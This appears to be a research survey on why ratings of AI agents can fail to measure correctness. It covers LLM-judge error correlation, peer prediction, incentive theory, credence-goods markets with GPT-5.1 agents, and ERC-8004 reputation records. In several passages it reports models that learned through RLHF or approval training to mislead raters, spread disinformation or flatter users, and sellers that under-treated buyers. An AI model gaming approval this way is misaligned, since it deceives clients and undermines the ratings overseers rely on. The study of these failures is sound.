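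When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented, so a client could still reasonably treat dissent as a reason to look more closely. But unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and the rate would have been only about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

A natural remedy is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families, using a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation c, the rate is

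e₁e₂ + c × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Lowering c to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%, whereas keeping c at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate models can therefore prevent more shared errors than choosing models whose errors are less correlated.

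Models from different families can still accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Ding found that stronger commercial models, GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high consistency, though that comparison covered only 46 questions.

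### Reputations built from peers' scores

*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic reputation filtering, which builds agents' reputations from the scores they give one another's work. Each agent proposes a solution, and the other agents score it. The system averages the scores, weighting each one by e to the power of the scorer's reputation, divided by the sum of these values for all participants. Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so the most trusted agent's score can count at most e, or about 2.7, times as much as the least trusted agent's.

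Call the weighted average w and the agent's reputation r. If w reaches a threshold set for the task,

new r = r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r).

If it falls short,

new r = r − 0.1 × w × r.

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. With marks expressed as fractions, a successful agent with a mark of w = 0.8 rises to 0.54. A failing agent with w = 0.5 drops to 0.475, but one with w = 0.1 drops only to 0.495. The printed formula therefore takes the least reputation away for the worst work, although Lou and colleagues describe the opposite. The system then chooses agents for the next round by weighing reputation and cost, with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried.

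With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 88.3% for the best rival system. On logic puzzles it reached 70.5%, compared with 66.2%. It also learned to separate strong agents from weak ones within 30 tasks.

However, every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to work at low, medium or high ability. The low setting called for very simple and mostly incorrect answers. The marking instructions contained no ability setting, so a weak agent could apparently judge as well as a strong one. DRF thus showed that competent judges can detect deliberately poor work, but it did not test raters who share the provider's blind spot.

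*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in guarding against shared influence. It is for groups of agents that answer the same question and then combine their answers, when some agents may be malicious. It first scores each answer for support, mainly by how many agents and how many different models agree with it. Copies of one model count as a single source of evidence.

A small language model, trained to classify answers as right or wrong, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. MiniRep combines the two:

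quality = support + 0.75 × (verifier's estimate − support).

Although the system relies on agreement, the verifier's estimate normally has a weight of 75% in this score. The weight drops to about 64% when support is at least 0.8 and the verifier's estimate is lower. An answer with support of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.2 therefore scores about 0.45. Bad formatting can lower the score by up to a quarter.

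Each agent's long-term quality starts at 0.3, and the update after its nth earlier valid answer is

new average = ((12 + n) × old average + quality) / (13 + n).

The starting value counts as much as 12 past answers, so an agent with ten answers of quality 0.8 reaches only 0.53. A separate record of recent quality moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% towards a better one. The weight of an agent's vote depends on these records, the quality of its current answer and signs of manipulation. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of copies, so three equally weighted copies of one model together count at most 1.11 times as much as a single copy.

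The experiments used ten agents, three of them malicious in the attacked runs, and 100 tasks of each type. On competition mathematics without attacks, MiniRep was right on 66.75% of tasks, compared with 59.25% for the best alternative. With attacks, it was right on 61.95%, compared with 54.37%. It was less successful on other tasks. On programming without attacks, it scored 77.75%, below the 79.5% of a plain majority method, and with attacks it led by only 0.23 points.

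These results required a registry of which agents shared a model, and malicious agents made up at most 30% of the group. They also required a verifier trained on outcome labels, which are missing for work that nobody can check. The other reputation systems also received the verifier's assessments, but only after each task, while MiniRep could use them before choosing an answer. Some of MiniRep's lead in mathematics may therefore come from the verifier's assessment of the current answer rather than from the agents' reputations.

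### Paying raters without an answer key

Agreement can also serve as an incentive. Even a rater that could find an error may not bother to look, or may prefer to flatter the provider. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report.

Suppose half of all contract summaries are accurate, and a rater who reads one carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time. Two raters read the same summary independently. If the first rates it accurate, the chance that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first rates it inaccurate, the chance that the second rates it accurate is 32%.

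The payment system uses these figures to convert each report into a forecast of the other rater's report, and pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. After a report of "correct", the forecast probability that the other rater also says "correct" is 0.68. If the other rater does, the payment is 1 − 0.32² ≈ $0.90. If not, it is 1 − 0.68² ≈ $0.54.

| Rater's report | Other rater says "correct" | Other rater says "wrong" |
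|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | $0.90 | $0.54 |
| "Wrong" | $0.54 | $0.90 |

A rater who believes the summary is correct expects 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.54 ≈ $0.78 for saying so and about $0.65 for lying. A rater who believes it is wrong also expects more for saying so than for lying. Honest reporting is therefore each rater's best choice if the others are honest. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the raters need a common prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about how quality and judgments are related, and what one rater sees must help predict what the other will report.

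The guarantee applies only to what raters believe, which may be wrong. Two raters who make the same mistake about an indemnity clause will honestly report that the summary is correct, and each will receive $0.90. A lawyer who spots the mistake but expects 90% of other raters to miss it would earn about $0.57 on average for an honest report and $0.86 for a false one. The false report earns more because the lawyer knows the others are likely to miss the mistake, which violates the assumption that all raters share a common prior.

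Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can score a minority answer above the majority one. Raters give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than raters predicted. Suppose 30% of raters call a summary wrong, while the typical prediction was 15%. The answer "wrong" scores ln(0.30/0.15) ≈ 0.69, and "correct" scores ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19, although most raters chose it. Raters also score points for accurate predictions.

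Prelec's original guarantee needs an unlimited number of raters, though later versions work with small groups. The scheme also still rewards honest opinion. If no rater notices the swapped companies, nobody answers "wrong", so there is no correct rating to reward.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models make it possible to apply peer prediction to long written answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict the answers of others. The score for a single comparison is

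ln(probability of the other answer, given this answer) − ln(probability of the other answer alone).

If seeing the scored answer raises the expert's probability for another participant's answer from 0.1 to 0.2, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the score is −0.69. The method adds up these scores over all participants and experts. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes, while a misleading answer makes other people's responses harder to predict.

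Qiu and colleagues prove that if all models share a common prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. The required number depends on two measures of how much beliefs vary. If these add up to 2, about 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that lying on a yes-or-no question gains at most 0.1. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

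The experiments used much smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the scoring method. In the training test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the trained model. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters to choose the better answers worked less well.

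Weak experts had an advantage in detecting deception. They are less able than strong experts to work out an answer alone, so they depend more on what they read, and both honest help and deception change their predictions more. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. It often failed on individual questions, where the honest answer scored higher than the deceptive one between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models involved.

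Qiu and colleagues also correlated each answer's score with whether it was correct, which indicates how well the method detects honest mistakes:

| Method | 0.5-billion-parameter expert or judge | 7-billion-parameter expert or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary AI judge | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with the small model, but with the large one it tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are often low, so they also compared average scores with average accuracy across categories of questions. This correlation was 0.50 overall. It was 0.80 in mathematics, where answer keys are easiest to obtain, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

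The result also depended on who else was in the group. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored higher.

### Raters who agree without looking

In the payment table above, raters who always say "correct" receive $0.90 every time, which is more than the $0.78 they would expect from careful, honest work. They also do not have to read anything. Nobody gains by being the only honest rater, so everyone saying "correct" is also an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that peer-prediction schemes always have some equilibrium in which reports reveal nothing.

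Designers can make such equilibria less attractive by comparing reports on several tasks. One rule rewards a rater for agreeing with another on the same summary, then subtracts the rate at which their reports match on different summaries. Raters who always say "correct" now earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same summary and 50% on different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average.

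Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that raters can get around this rule by basing their ratings on a feature that everyone can see with little effort. Their main example is students grading one another's essays, who could all grade by length or grammar instead of the argument. Suppose half of the contract summaries have neat headings, and headings are unrelated to correctness. Raters who call exactly those summaries correct always agree on the same summary and give matching ratings to different summaries 50% of the time. They therefore earn 0.5, almost three times as much as honest raters.

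The problem affects every scheme that works with any group of three or more raters, needs no advance knowledge of how their judgments are related, and pays them based only on their reports. Such a scheme cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something else. Gao and colleagues prove that, if careful reading takes effort, each of these schemes has situations in which all raters would be better off using a cue that takes little effort to check.

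Gao and colleagues propose instead that a trusted evaluator check some of the work. Raters earn a reward for matching the evaluator if their report is checked, and a fixed payment if it is not. Gao and colleagues compared this scheme with one that combines checks and peer prediction, and asked how often the evaluator must check to make honesty attractive.

Continue the example with an evaluator who is always right, and suppose that careful reading costs a rater 0.03. Apply the rule about different summaries to the checks as well. An honest rater then earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from a check, and a rater who uses the headings earns 0. With a fixed payment for unchecked work, careful reading is worthwhile if

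0.3 × (chance of a check) ≥ 0.03,

so checking 10% of reports is enough, whatever the other raters do. If peer prediction determines the payment for unchecked work, honesty must compete with the 0.5 that raters can earn from headings. Honest raters as a group do better only if the evaluator checks at least 56% of reports.

Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction never reduces the amount of checking required if raters would prefer to coordinate on a low-effort cue when reading takes no effort and nobody checks. Under natural assumptions, every scheme of this kind that they knew of met this condition. They count a scheme as successful only if honesty is at least as good for every rater as any other equilibrium. A registry that expects raters to be honest by habit may not need such a strong guarantee.

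Experiments with people give mixed results on whether raters coordinate in this way. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a simple game that researchers ran with online workers in 2014. Workers reported less truthfully under peer prediction than with no incentive to be truthful, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false reports. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people did report truthfully.

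### Later replies

Several newer mechanisms are designed to remove the reward for relying on cues that take little effort to use. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) deals with workers who submit a language model's labels instead of their own. Its mechanism collects sample labels from a language model and rewards workers only for agreement beyond what those labels explain. In the contract example, the designer would compare summaries with headings only with each other, and do the same for summaries without headings. Raters who follow the headings then give the same report on every summary within a group, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest raters still earn 0.18. However, the designer must know the cue in advance, and raters could switch to a different one.

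*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to written reviews. A language model predicts one review from another. In one version, the model also sees a synopsis of the work under review, so a reviewer who only repeats the synopsis earns little. The guarantee depends on the model's predictions closely matching the real relationship between reviews, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

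How peer prediction compares with spot checks also depends on how performance is measured. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier measures led to contradictory conclusions about the two approaches, and proposed a common scale that expresses a peer-prediction scheme's effectiveness in terms of spot-checking. A registry could use this scale to decide whether peer prediction is worth using when raters put in some effort.

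Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proposes rewarding a rater for placing pairs of items in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Truthful ranking is the best strategy in a class of models, including standard ones where raters' rankings scatter around a common order. If that common order puts polished summaries above correct ones, truthful raters will reproduce it.

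## What happens when agents adapt to the ratings?

Good ratings bring a provider more work, so its operator has a reason to learn what raises them. A more accurate model may raise them, but so may smoother prose, a more confident closing message or fewer admissions of failure, often at a lower cost.

### Accuracy and presentation

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice in a 1991 paper on workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If pay depends on the measured tasks, and effort on one task leaves less for the rest, workers neglect whatever the employer cannot measure. In teaching, one of their examples, pay linked to test scores encourages teachers to drill pupils for the test instead of developing their curiosity and creative thinking. When an important task cannot be measured, the best contract may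 be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided that workers will put in some effort without one.

For a provider that earns its living through its reputation, the measured quantity is the approval share, s = b + (a − b)p. Extra work on accuracy that raises the correctness rate by Δp raises approval by

(a − b) × Δp.

Extra work on presentation that makes wrong answers more convincing, and so raises b by Δb, raises approval by

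(1 − p) × Δb.

Suppose an operator has ten hours to improve an agent that is right 60% of the time. Clients approve 90% of its correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Each hour spent on accuracy adds 2 percentage points to the correctness rate, and each hour spent on presentation adds 3 points to the approval of wrong outputs:

| Ten hours spent on | Correctness rate | Approval of wrong outputs | Approval share | Approved errors per 100 jobs |
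|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| Half on each | 70% | 65% | 82.5% | 19.5 |
| Presentation | 60% | 80% | 86% | 32 |

The operator gets the best score by spending all ten hours on presentation, which leaves clients with more than three times as many unnoticed errors as they would have if the operator spent those hours on accuracy. If the score were based on outcome labels, the operator would spend all ten hours on accuracy.

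The choice also tends to reinforce itself. At the start, an hour of accuracy work adds 0.8 points of approval. Once presentation has raised b to 80%, the same hour adds only 0.2 points, because clients now approve wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Presentation also raises approval most for the providers with the most errors. It adds 1.2 points an hour for the agent that is right 60% of the time, but only 0.15 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

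The argument depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort, which they don't always do. An agent that has to lay out each party's obligations side by side may notice a contradiction it would otherwise have missed, so a better layout could also improve accuracy.

How agents adapt also depends on how their errors come to light. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture on the economic theory, describes a 2013 model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment and customers learn about it from occasional public events. If the events are breakdowns that only a low-quality firm suffers, firms with good reputations keep investing to protect them, while firms with poor reputations may cut corners and stop investing entirely after a breakdown. If the events are breakthroughs that only a high-quality firm achieves, a firm stops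 investing after each one and starts again when its reputation has fallen far enough. If the events are equally likely at either quality, no firm ever invests. A reversed indemnity clause that is discovered after a fire is a breakdown, so in this model the fear of exposure would mainly discipline providers that already have a good reputation to lose.

### Selection and training without intent

The same thing can happen without anyone setting out to mislead clients. In the earlier example, the plain provider is right 80% of the time and wins 78% approval, while the polished one is right 60% of the time and wins 90%. If they begin with equal amounts of work and their shares grow each round in proportion to their approval, the ratio of polished to plain work rises by a factor of 0.90/0.78 ≈ 1.15 per round. The polished provider has 81% of the work after 10 rounds and 95% after 20. By then the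 average correctness rate has fallen from 70% to 61%, although neither provider has changed its behaviour.

Customers sometimes favor experts who give them good news. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examined vehicle emission inspections in California, where garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and demand also responded to a garage's failure rate across all its customers. Drivers have reason to want a pass even if their car pollutes, since much of the harm falls on other people. Someone who orders a contract review should prefer an accurate warning to a false reassurance, but can act on that preference only if they can tell which one they have received.

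Training can have a similar effect within a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people had three to ten minutes to judge answers whose correctness the researchers knew. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems, so b rose while p did not.

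Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over audiences simulated by other language models. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social-media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, or fooled by different things, so these effects may differ in size with human clients.

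In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Training on approval does not always make a model less truthful. One of the ten comparisons in El and Zou's experiments showed no increase in misbehaviour. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings in 2022, invented information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. The raters were hired for the job, had the source text and were told to value truthfulness. The models were far weaker than today's, and their inventions were probably easier to spot. Still, the contrast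 with Wen and colleagues' results suggests that the outcome depends on whether raters can catch errors in the time they have.

### A market for lemons

A new client often has no ratings and must start with an operator's claims about its agent. In 1970 George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't check sellers' claims. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only for average quality. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average quality then falls, and the price falls with it.

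Mittal applies this to the skills that agents advertise. Current protocols for connecting agents let an operator list a skill but have no field for how often the agent gets it right. In an example from the paper's simulation, a reliable provider is right 92% of the time and an unreliable one 55%, and both can publish the same description at no cost. If half the providers are of each kind, a client can expect 73.5% accuracy from any of them and will pay accordingly. An operator that pays to raise its agent's accuracy from 55% to 92% still gets the price of an average agent, so in the model no operator does, and accuracy falls to 55% across the market. Reliable providers may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

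Mittal proposes making overclaiming cost a provider more than it gains. Suppose providers can earn a credential by completing a test. Clients can then tell reliable providers from unreliable ones if the credential costs a reliable provider at most g, the gain from passing as reliable, and costs an unreliable one more than g. If reliable providers can earn it at no cost, the condition becomes c > g, where c is the extra cost to an unreliable provider of faking the result.

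Reputation can supply part of c, because an exposed overclaimer loses future income. Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly

q × g × δ / (1 − δ),

where q is the chance per period that clients detect the overclaim and δ is the provider's discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the loss exceeds the gain if q is above one in nine. With δ = 0.99, a chance of about 1% is enough. A very patient provider can therefore be kept honest by rare detection, but if q is zero, the expected loss is zero however patient the provider is.

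Mittal makes clear that this is a model, not a field measurement. In the simulation, averaged over 24 runs, reliability collapses within a few rounds when claims are free and recovers once c exceeds g. The simulation used no language models. Mittal set the providers' reliabilities by hand and assumed that there was some way to establish correctness. The credential also requires at least some tasks with checkable answers, on which reliable providers do better. Mittal concedes that a protocol may be unable to solve the problem where clients cannot construct such tests.

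In the model, providers also know whether they are reliable. A higher penalty for false claims does not deter an operator who mistakenly believes a claim is true, though it might persuade them to test the agent before advertising it.

Clients don't necessarily gain when claims become more credible, either. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models a single expert who sets prices and diagnoses a client's problem. With some probability, a monitor forces the expert to report the diagnosis truthfully. Once that probability is high enough, the expert chooses a fully informative test, but also sets prices that capture the whole benefit of the treatment. More monitoring then raises the expert's profit and leaves the client only as well off as before. Competition between experts might pass some of the benefit to clients, but the model doesn't include it.

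### When an honest expert avoids the right answer

In the lemons model, the problem is providers that pretend to be better than they are. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which an expert's wish to look good destroys the market, even though the expert is competent and wants what the clients want.

The expert is a car mechanic who serves a new motorist in each period. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair gives the motorist a payoff of 1 and the wrong one gives a payoff of -2. A good mechanic gets the same payoffs as the motorist. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done in the past, but not whether the cars needed them, and they can stay at home for a payoff of 0.

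If everyone knew the mechanic was good, honest repairs and steady business would be an equilibrium. Now let motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The argument then runs backwards:

1. After eight replacements in a row, the probability that the mechanic is bad is about 72%. Hiring is worthwhile only below 67%, so nobody hires.
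2. Consider a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, and whose next customer really does need an eighth. Doing the right repair would end the business. Doing a tune-up would be wrong, but it would prove that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does it. A mechanic who cares enough about the future does the tune-up.
3. Motorists can work this out. After seven replacements, they expect a tune-up whatever the car needs, which is right only half the time and costs them 0.5 on average. So nobody hires after seven.
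4. Now six replacements is the point at which one more would end the business, and the same reasoning applies. Repeating it leads all the way back to the first customer.

With these numbers, the mechanic loses all business if the discount factor is above 3/4. Wolitzky gives this version of the proof, which assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, motorists can still hire the mechanic occasionally in some equilibria, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. This reverses Fudenberg and Levine's result, in which a patient provider can benefit from its reputation.

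Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, show that this happens only when clients are free to stay away, which also means that the expert gets no chance to repair a damaged reputation. Every kind of behaviour that would attract clients must also sometimes look like that of a bad expert. Letting motorists see how their cars run after a repair does not remove the effect unless that information is perfectly accurate. Adding some mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation, helps only if there are enough of them. When both these mechanics and bad mechanics are rare, the good ones must vastly outnumber the bad.

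An AI contract reviewer could face the same pressure. If some operators run reviewers that flag every contract as dangerous to sell a second, more expensive review, a good reviewer that has met several dangerous contracts in a row might be tempted to pass the next one, whether or not it is dangerous. Similarly, if some agents decline difficult jobs to save computing costs, a conscientious agent that has truthfully reported several failures would have a reason to produce an answer next time, even a bad one. The low ratings that people already give to refusals would add to this incentive.

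Wolitzky also describes a simpler problem, from 1990 work by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, that affects advisers who want to look competent. Suppose 80% of contracts are safe. Half of all advisers always recognise a dangerous one, and the other half guess at random. If everyone reports honestly and nobody learns the truth, an adviser who says "safe" has a 62% chance of being competent, while one who says "dangerous" has only a 29% chance. So even a competent adviser who has no wish to flatter clients will look more competent by telling them what they already expect.

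Ely and Välimäki show that the losses from the mechanic's trap are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. A company that expects to send a provider hundreds of contracts has more reason than a client with a single contract to hire the provider after a run of warnings, because the company can use what it learns in later dealings.

### Experiments with visible failures

Theory does not settle how sellers and buyers behave in practice. In the credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had either a small problem or a serious one, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A small treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a large treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A buyer whose problem was solved earned 10 minus the price, and a buyer who chose not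 to trade received 1.6.

Sellers could cheat by under-treating, which means giving the small treatment for a serious problem, or by overcharging, which means giving the small treatment and billing for the large one. In the versions where the computer paired each buyer with a seller, and buyers could not verify which treatment they had received, the results were:

| Rules | Buyers who traded | Under-treatment of serious problems | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
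|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sellers | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Recognisable sellers | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Anonymous sellers, liable for solving the problem | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |

When buyers could recognise sellers, sellers billed more moderately and attracted more buyers, but under-treatment did not fall, and the difference in total gains was not statistically significant. Liability, a rule that the seller must provide a treatment that works, made a much larger difference. It did not stop overcharging, but overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the seller, while under-treatment wastes the treatment.

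In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran almost the same market with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. Buyers could choose among the four sellers after seeing their prices. Erlei and Meub told some sellers to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise the two parties' joint payoff, and they gave default sellers no objective. In half of the conditions buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next, and in the other half the sellers' labels changed between rounds. Each condition had 15 simulated markets of 16 rounds.

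The table gives average totals per market, adding up the four buyers or the four sellers. In each cell, the first figure is for recognisable sellers and the second for anonymous ones:

| Sellers' objective | Buyers' total | Sellers' total | Serious problems under-treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 55 / 160 | 100 / 84 | 100% / 100% |
| None (default) | 184 / 103 | 139 / 131 | 87% / 100% |
| Fairness | 283 / 355 | 59 / −1 | 5% / 2% |
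| Joint payoff | 411 / 399 | −68 / −52 | 3% / 6% |

Four buyers who stayed out of the market for all 16 rounds would have earned 102. With self-interested sellers, buyers who could recognise the sellers did much worse than those who could not, and worse than if they had never bought anything. With default sellers, recognition had the opposite effect. Erlei and Meub attribute the poor results to buyers who looked mainly at prices. Once prices were low enough, these buyers kept buying from sellers who had repeatedly failed to solve their problems.

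However, part of the contrast seems to come from luck. Self-interested sellers under-treated every serious problem in both conditions, and their average price was almost the same, at 4.1 when buyers could recognise them and 3.9 when they were anonymous. The reported earnings are therefore possible only if about 48% of the treated problems were small with recognisable sellers and 69% with anonymous ones. With an even mix in both conditions, the same prices and behaviour would have earned buyers about 67 and 79. A similar adjustment for default sellers gives about 71 and 41. Reputation still hurts buyers slightly with self-interested sellers and helps them with default sellers, but the differences are much smaller, and buyers would have done better to stay out in all four cases.

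Erlei and Meub tested liability only in markets that lasted a single round. When there was no liability and buyers couldn't verify the treatment, they almost never entered unless the sellers were maximising the joint payoff. With liability, every buyer entered and under-treatment disappeared because the rules prohibited it, but default and self-interested sellers still overcharged. Enforcing liability requires someone to establish that the seller has failed. The software had this information in the experiments, but a court dealing with a wrong contract summary would first need an outcome label.

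Reputation did little to prevent under-treatment in either experiment, even though buyers could infer from their earnings whether the treatment had worked. Replacing each buyer's private memory with a public record might not have helped much. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that, in a market for an experience good, it made no difference whether buyers saw only their own past dealings or everyone's.

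The GPT-5.1 markets were also much more concentrated. With default sellers, sellers who attracted any buyers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about one and a half in the human markets. If AI clients concentrate on one provider like this, misleading ratings for that provider affect them all.

### Providers with good intentions

One reply is that a provider with good values needs no incentive from ratings, and the experiments give this some support. In the human markets with anonymous sellers and no rules against cheating, about a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. The GPT-5.1 sellers with fair or generous objectives hardly ever under-treated anyone, whether or not buyers could recognise them. The wording of the objective changed sellers' honesty far more than reputation did.

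Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also fits this reply. If a provider would work on accuracy anyway, linking its income to approval may only shift its effort from accuracy to presentation, so it might do better work for a fixed fee.

But sellers who maximised the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost an average of 60 per market, and most of the benefit went to buyers. An operator would have to subsidise such an agent or withdraw it. Fair-minded sellers roughly broke even or made a modest profit, but they often gave the large treatment for a small problem, apparently because this left the buyer and seller with more equal payoffs.

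*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which a larger share of honest experts can leave clients worse off overall. Some experts in this market are honest, others are opportunists, and clients can pay to look for a second opinion. As the share of honest experts rises, clients become more willing to accept the first recommendation, which gives the remaining opportunists more reason to cheat.

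An agent with good intentions can also lack the knowledge to help. Every seller in the GPT-5.1 markets received a free and perfectly accurate diagnosis of each buyer's problem, so a seller who wanted to help always knew how. An agent that makes a confident error lacks that knowledge.

Clients need to know which providers have good intentions, but any operator can claim to have them. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which human experts handed their decisions to a language-model agent whose written objective customers could read. Experts who cared about their customers could then win business from selfish ones. When the objective was hidden, people trusted the AI experts less than human ones. Publishing an agent's instructions could therefore help clients choose, if they can confirm that the agent really runs on them.

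## What do the reputation records of AI agents on public networks measure?

Clients can already look up ratings of AI agents on public networks. Many of these ratings follow ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Blockchains are public ledgers that many independent computers maintain together. The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can read the records, so researchers can examine what raters report.

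A record could measure three separate things about a job: whether it took place, whether the client was content, and whether the output was correct. The contract summary job took place and the client was content, but the summary was incorrect because it swapped the two companies.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. In the version now in use, the Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a file with the agent's name and description and the addresses where other software can reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

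A feedback record contains:

- the agent's number and the rater's blockchain address
- a positive or negative number, with up to 18 decimal places
- up to two tags, in the rater's own words, for what the number measures
- an optional link to a file, which can describe the task and include proof of payment.

A record's file may contain very little. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a record from 1 February, gives one agent a value of 95. Its file contains praise for "meticulous attention to detail" on a payment project but includes no task, output or payment. Quicknode displays another record for the same agent, timestamped about nine seconds later, with a value of 87 and a similarly general compliment. Neither record shows that the rater hired the agent.

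An earlier draft by De Rossi and his co-authors required a provider to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction. Requiring authorisation would have tied each rating to a client the provider had accepted, but a provider could have withheld authorisation from clients who seemed likely to complain, or granted it to its own accounts.

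### Ratings without evidence of a job

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
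| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
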